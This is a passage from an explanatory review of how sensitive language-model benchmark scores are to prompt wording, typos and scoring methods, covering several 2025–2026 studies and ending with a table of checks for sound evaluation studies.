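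Part of the drop comes from changes that make the task harder, rather than from wording. "Around 450 words" is a harder target than "at least 400", and an extra rule gives the model more to do. When the test included only the original prompt and its three rephrasings, GPT-5 passed all four in 90.4% of groups, a loss of 5.5 points. When three versions with an extra rule replaced the rephrasings, it passed all four in 86.5%.

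Letting models reason more usually made them more reliable, especially GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Models also rank differently on consistency than on accuracy. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among 26 open models on the original prompts, but 7th when models had to pass all ten versions of a prompt.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each with a question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

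The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on one try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The best, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least sometimes and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Even small error rates can produce such a gap. If each answer independently had a 3% chance of being wrong, 39% of runs of sixteen would contain at least one error. The test is also harder than a random set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are better evidence about how models interpret images than about how they follow written instructions.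 Still, they show that even the best models of November 2026 can answer a question correctly once and later get it, or a closely related one, wrong.

### Does the scoring method create the sensitivity?

Older studies found large effects of wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this effect comes from how researchers score the answers. A common method for multiple-choice tests counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without looking at its reply. Other methods search the reply for a fixed pattern and miss correct answers written in an unexpected form.

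Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. With probability scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (The paper gives the range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a deviation; 1.7 would fit.) Using the judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

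Rankings can be this stable without a judge model. On a mathematics test, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's. This is useful because judges make mistakes too, as when GPT-4o overrated the answers in ManyIFEval.

However, the paper's human evaluation found more sensitivity to the prompt template than its argument suggests. Human readers marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA-Diamond, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others.

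Vague prompts explain another part. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on sorting film reviews into positive and negative. With prompts that gave no instructions, the base version scored 69% when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave the two labels, but 4% when they read its replies. Most of the time it had continued the text without naming either label. With instructions, it scored 85% by probabilities and 73% by replies.

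Even with clear instructions, the base model's scores on written answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points over ten prompts. The chat version scored 91%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. So a base model can look extremely sensitive to wording on a task that its chat version does almost equally well with any clear prompt.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which found that recent models still lose accuracy when prompts contain typos or odd spacing. On six multiple-choice tests, the worst edit of this kind lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points for Claude and about 1 point or less for most open models, but by 5.7 points for GPT-5.

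They also split the variation in right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question across its versions

In the invented table, the variation between tasks is 0.035 and the variation within tasks is 0.125, so 78% of the total lies within tasks. For real models, Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variation to the changed prompts. They call this share an upper bound because they ran each version once, so it includes random differences between runs. Reporting the worst edit in each group also inflates the loss. If noise alone gives scores a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the lowest of five scores will average 2.2 points below the mean.

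The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that a sensible paraphrase seldom changes a chat model's average score by much. Typos do more damage, and they may make a question harder to read rather than just reword it. Individual answers change more often than averages do, which matters when a particular answer has to be right.

Automatic scoring of code can also mislead when the tests are faulty. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a Java function that should return the distinct numbers in a list in sorted order. The model's code never sorted them. It passed the original test because the numbers happened to come out in order, but failed a stricter test that included negative numbers. If a longer prompt had led the model to sort the numbers, the original test would have shown no improvement.

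### Checks that a sound study needs

A significant result only shows that something other than chance changed the score. The checks below help establish whether the part of the prompt under study caused the change.

| Check | False conclusion that it prevents |
|---|---|
| Add visible, neutral filler of the same length to the comparison prompt | The new rules did harm, when any text of that length would have done the same |
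| Allow enough output, and count truncated answers separately | Reasoning led to a bad algorithm, when the program only broke off |
| Extract the code reliably, and read a sample of the failures | The program was wrong, when the script failed to find it |
| Score with a program where possible, using thorough tests | The model keeps its rules or its code works, when the judge or the tests were lenient |
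| Try several wordings of each prompt | Asking for reasoning hurts, when only one phrase does |
| Use current models | A weakness of an old model still limits new ones |

The filler has to stay visible because masking it can lower scores by itself.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) is a useful example of how to score programs. It compares two ways of presenting the same theory, requires the same strict output format for both, and checks the resulting programs by running them on fixed numerical inputs rather than relying on a pattern search or a judge.

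Testing several wordings of a prompt helps only if the study also allows for noise. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), which asks when small models are good enough for an agent's minor tasks, tested four phrasings. It decided in advance that a model would qualify only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the required score. Three results crossed that score under a new phrasing but failed this rule, because the crossings were within sampling noise.

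The choice of model can matter more than any of these refinements. In tests by Dong and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B passed all ten versions in 57.1% of the groups, and Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, did so in 71.0%.
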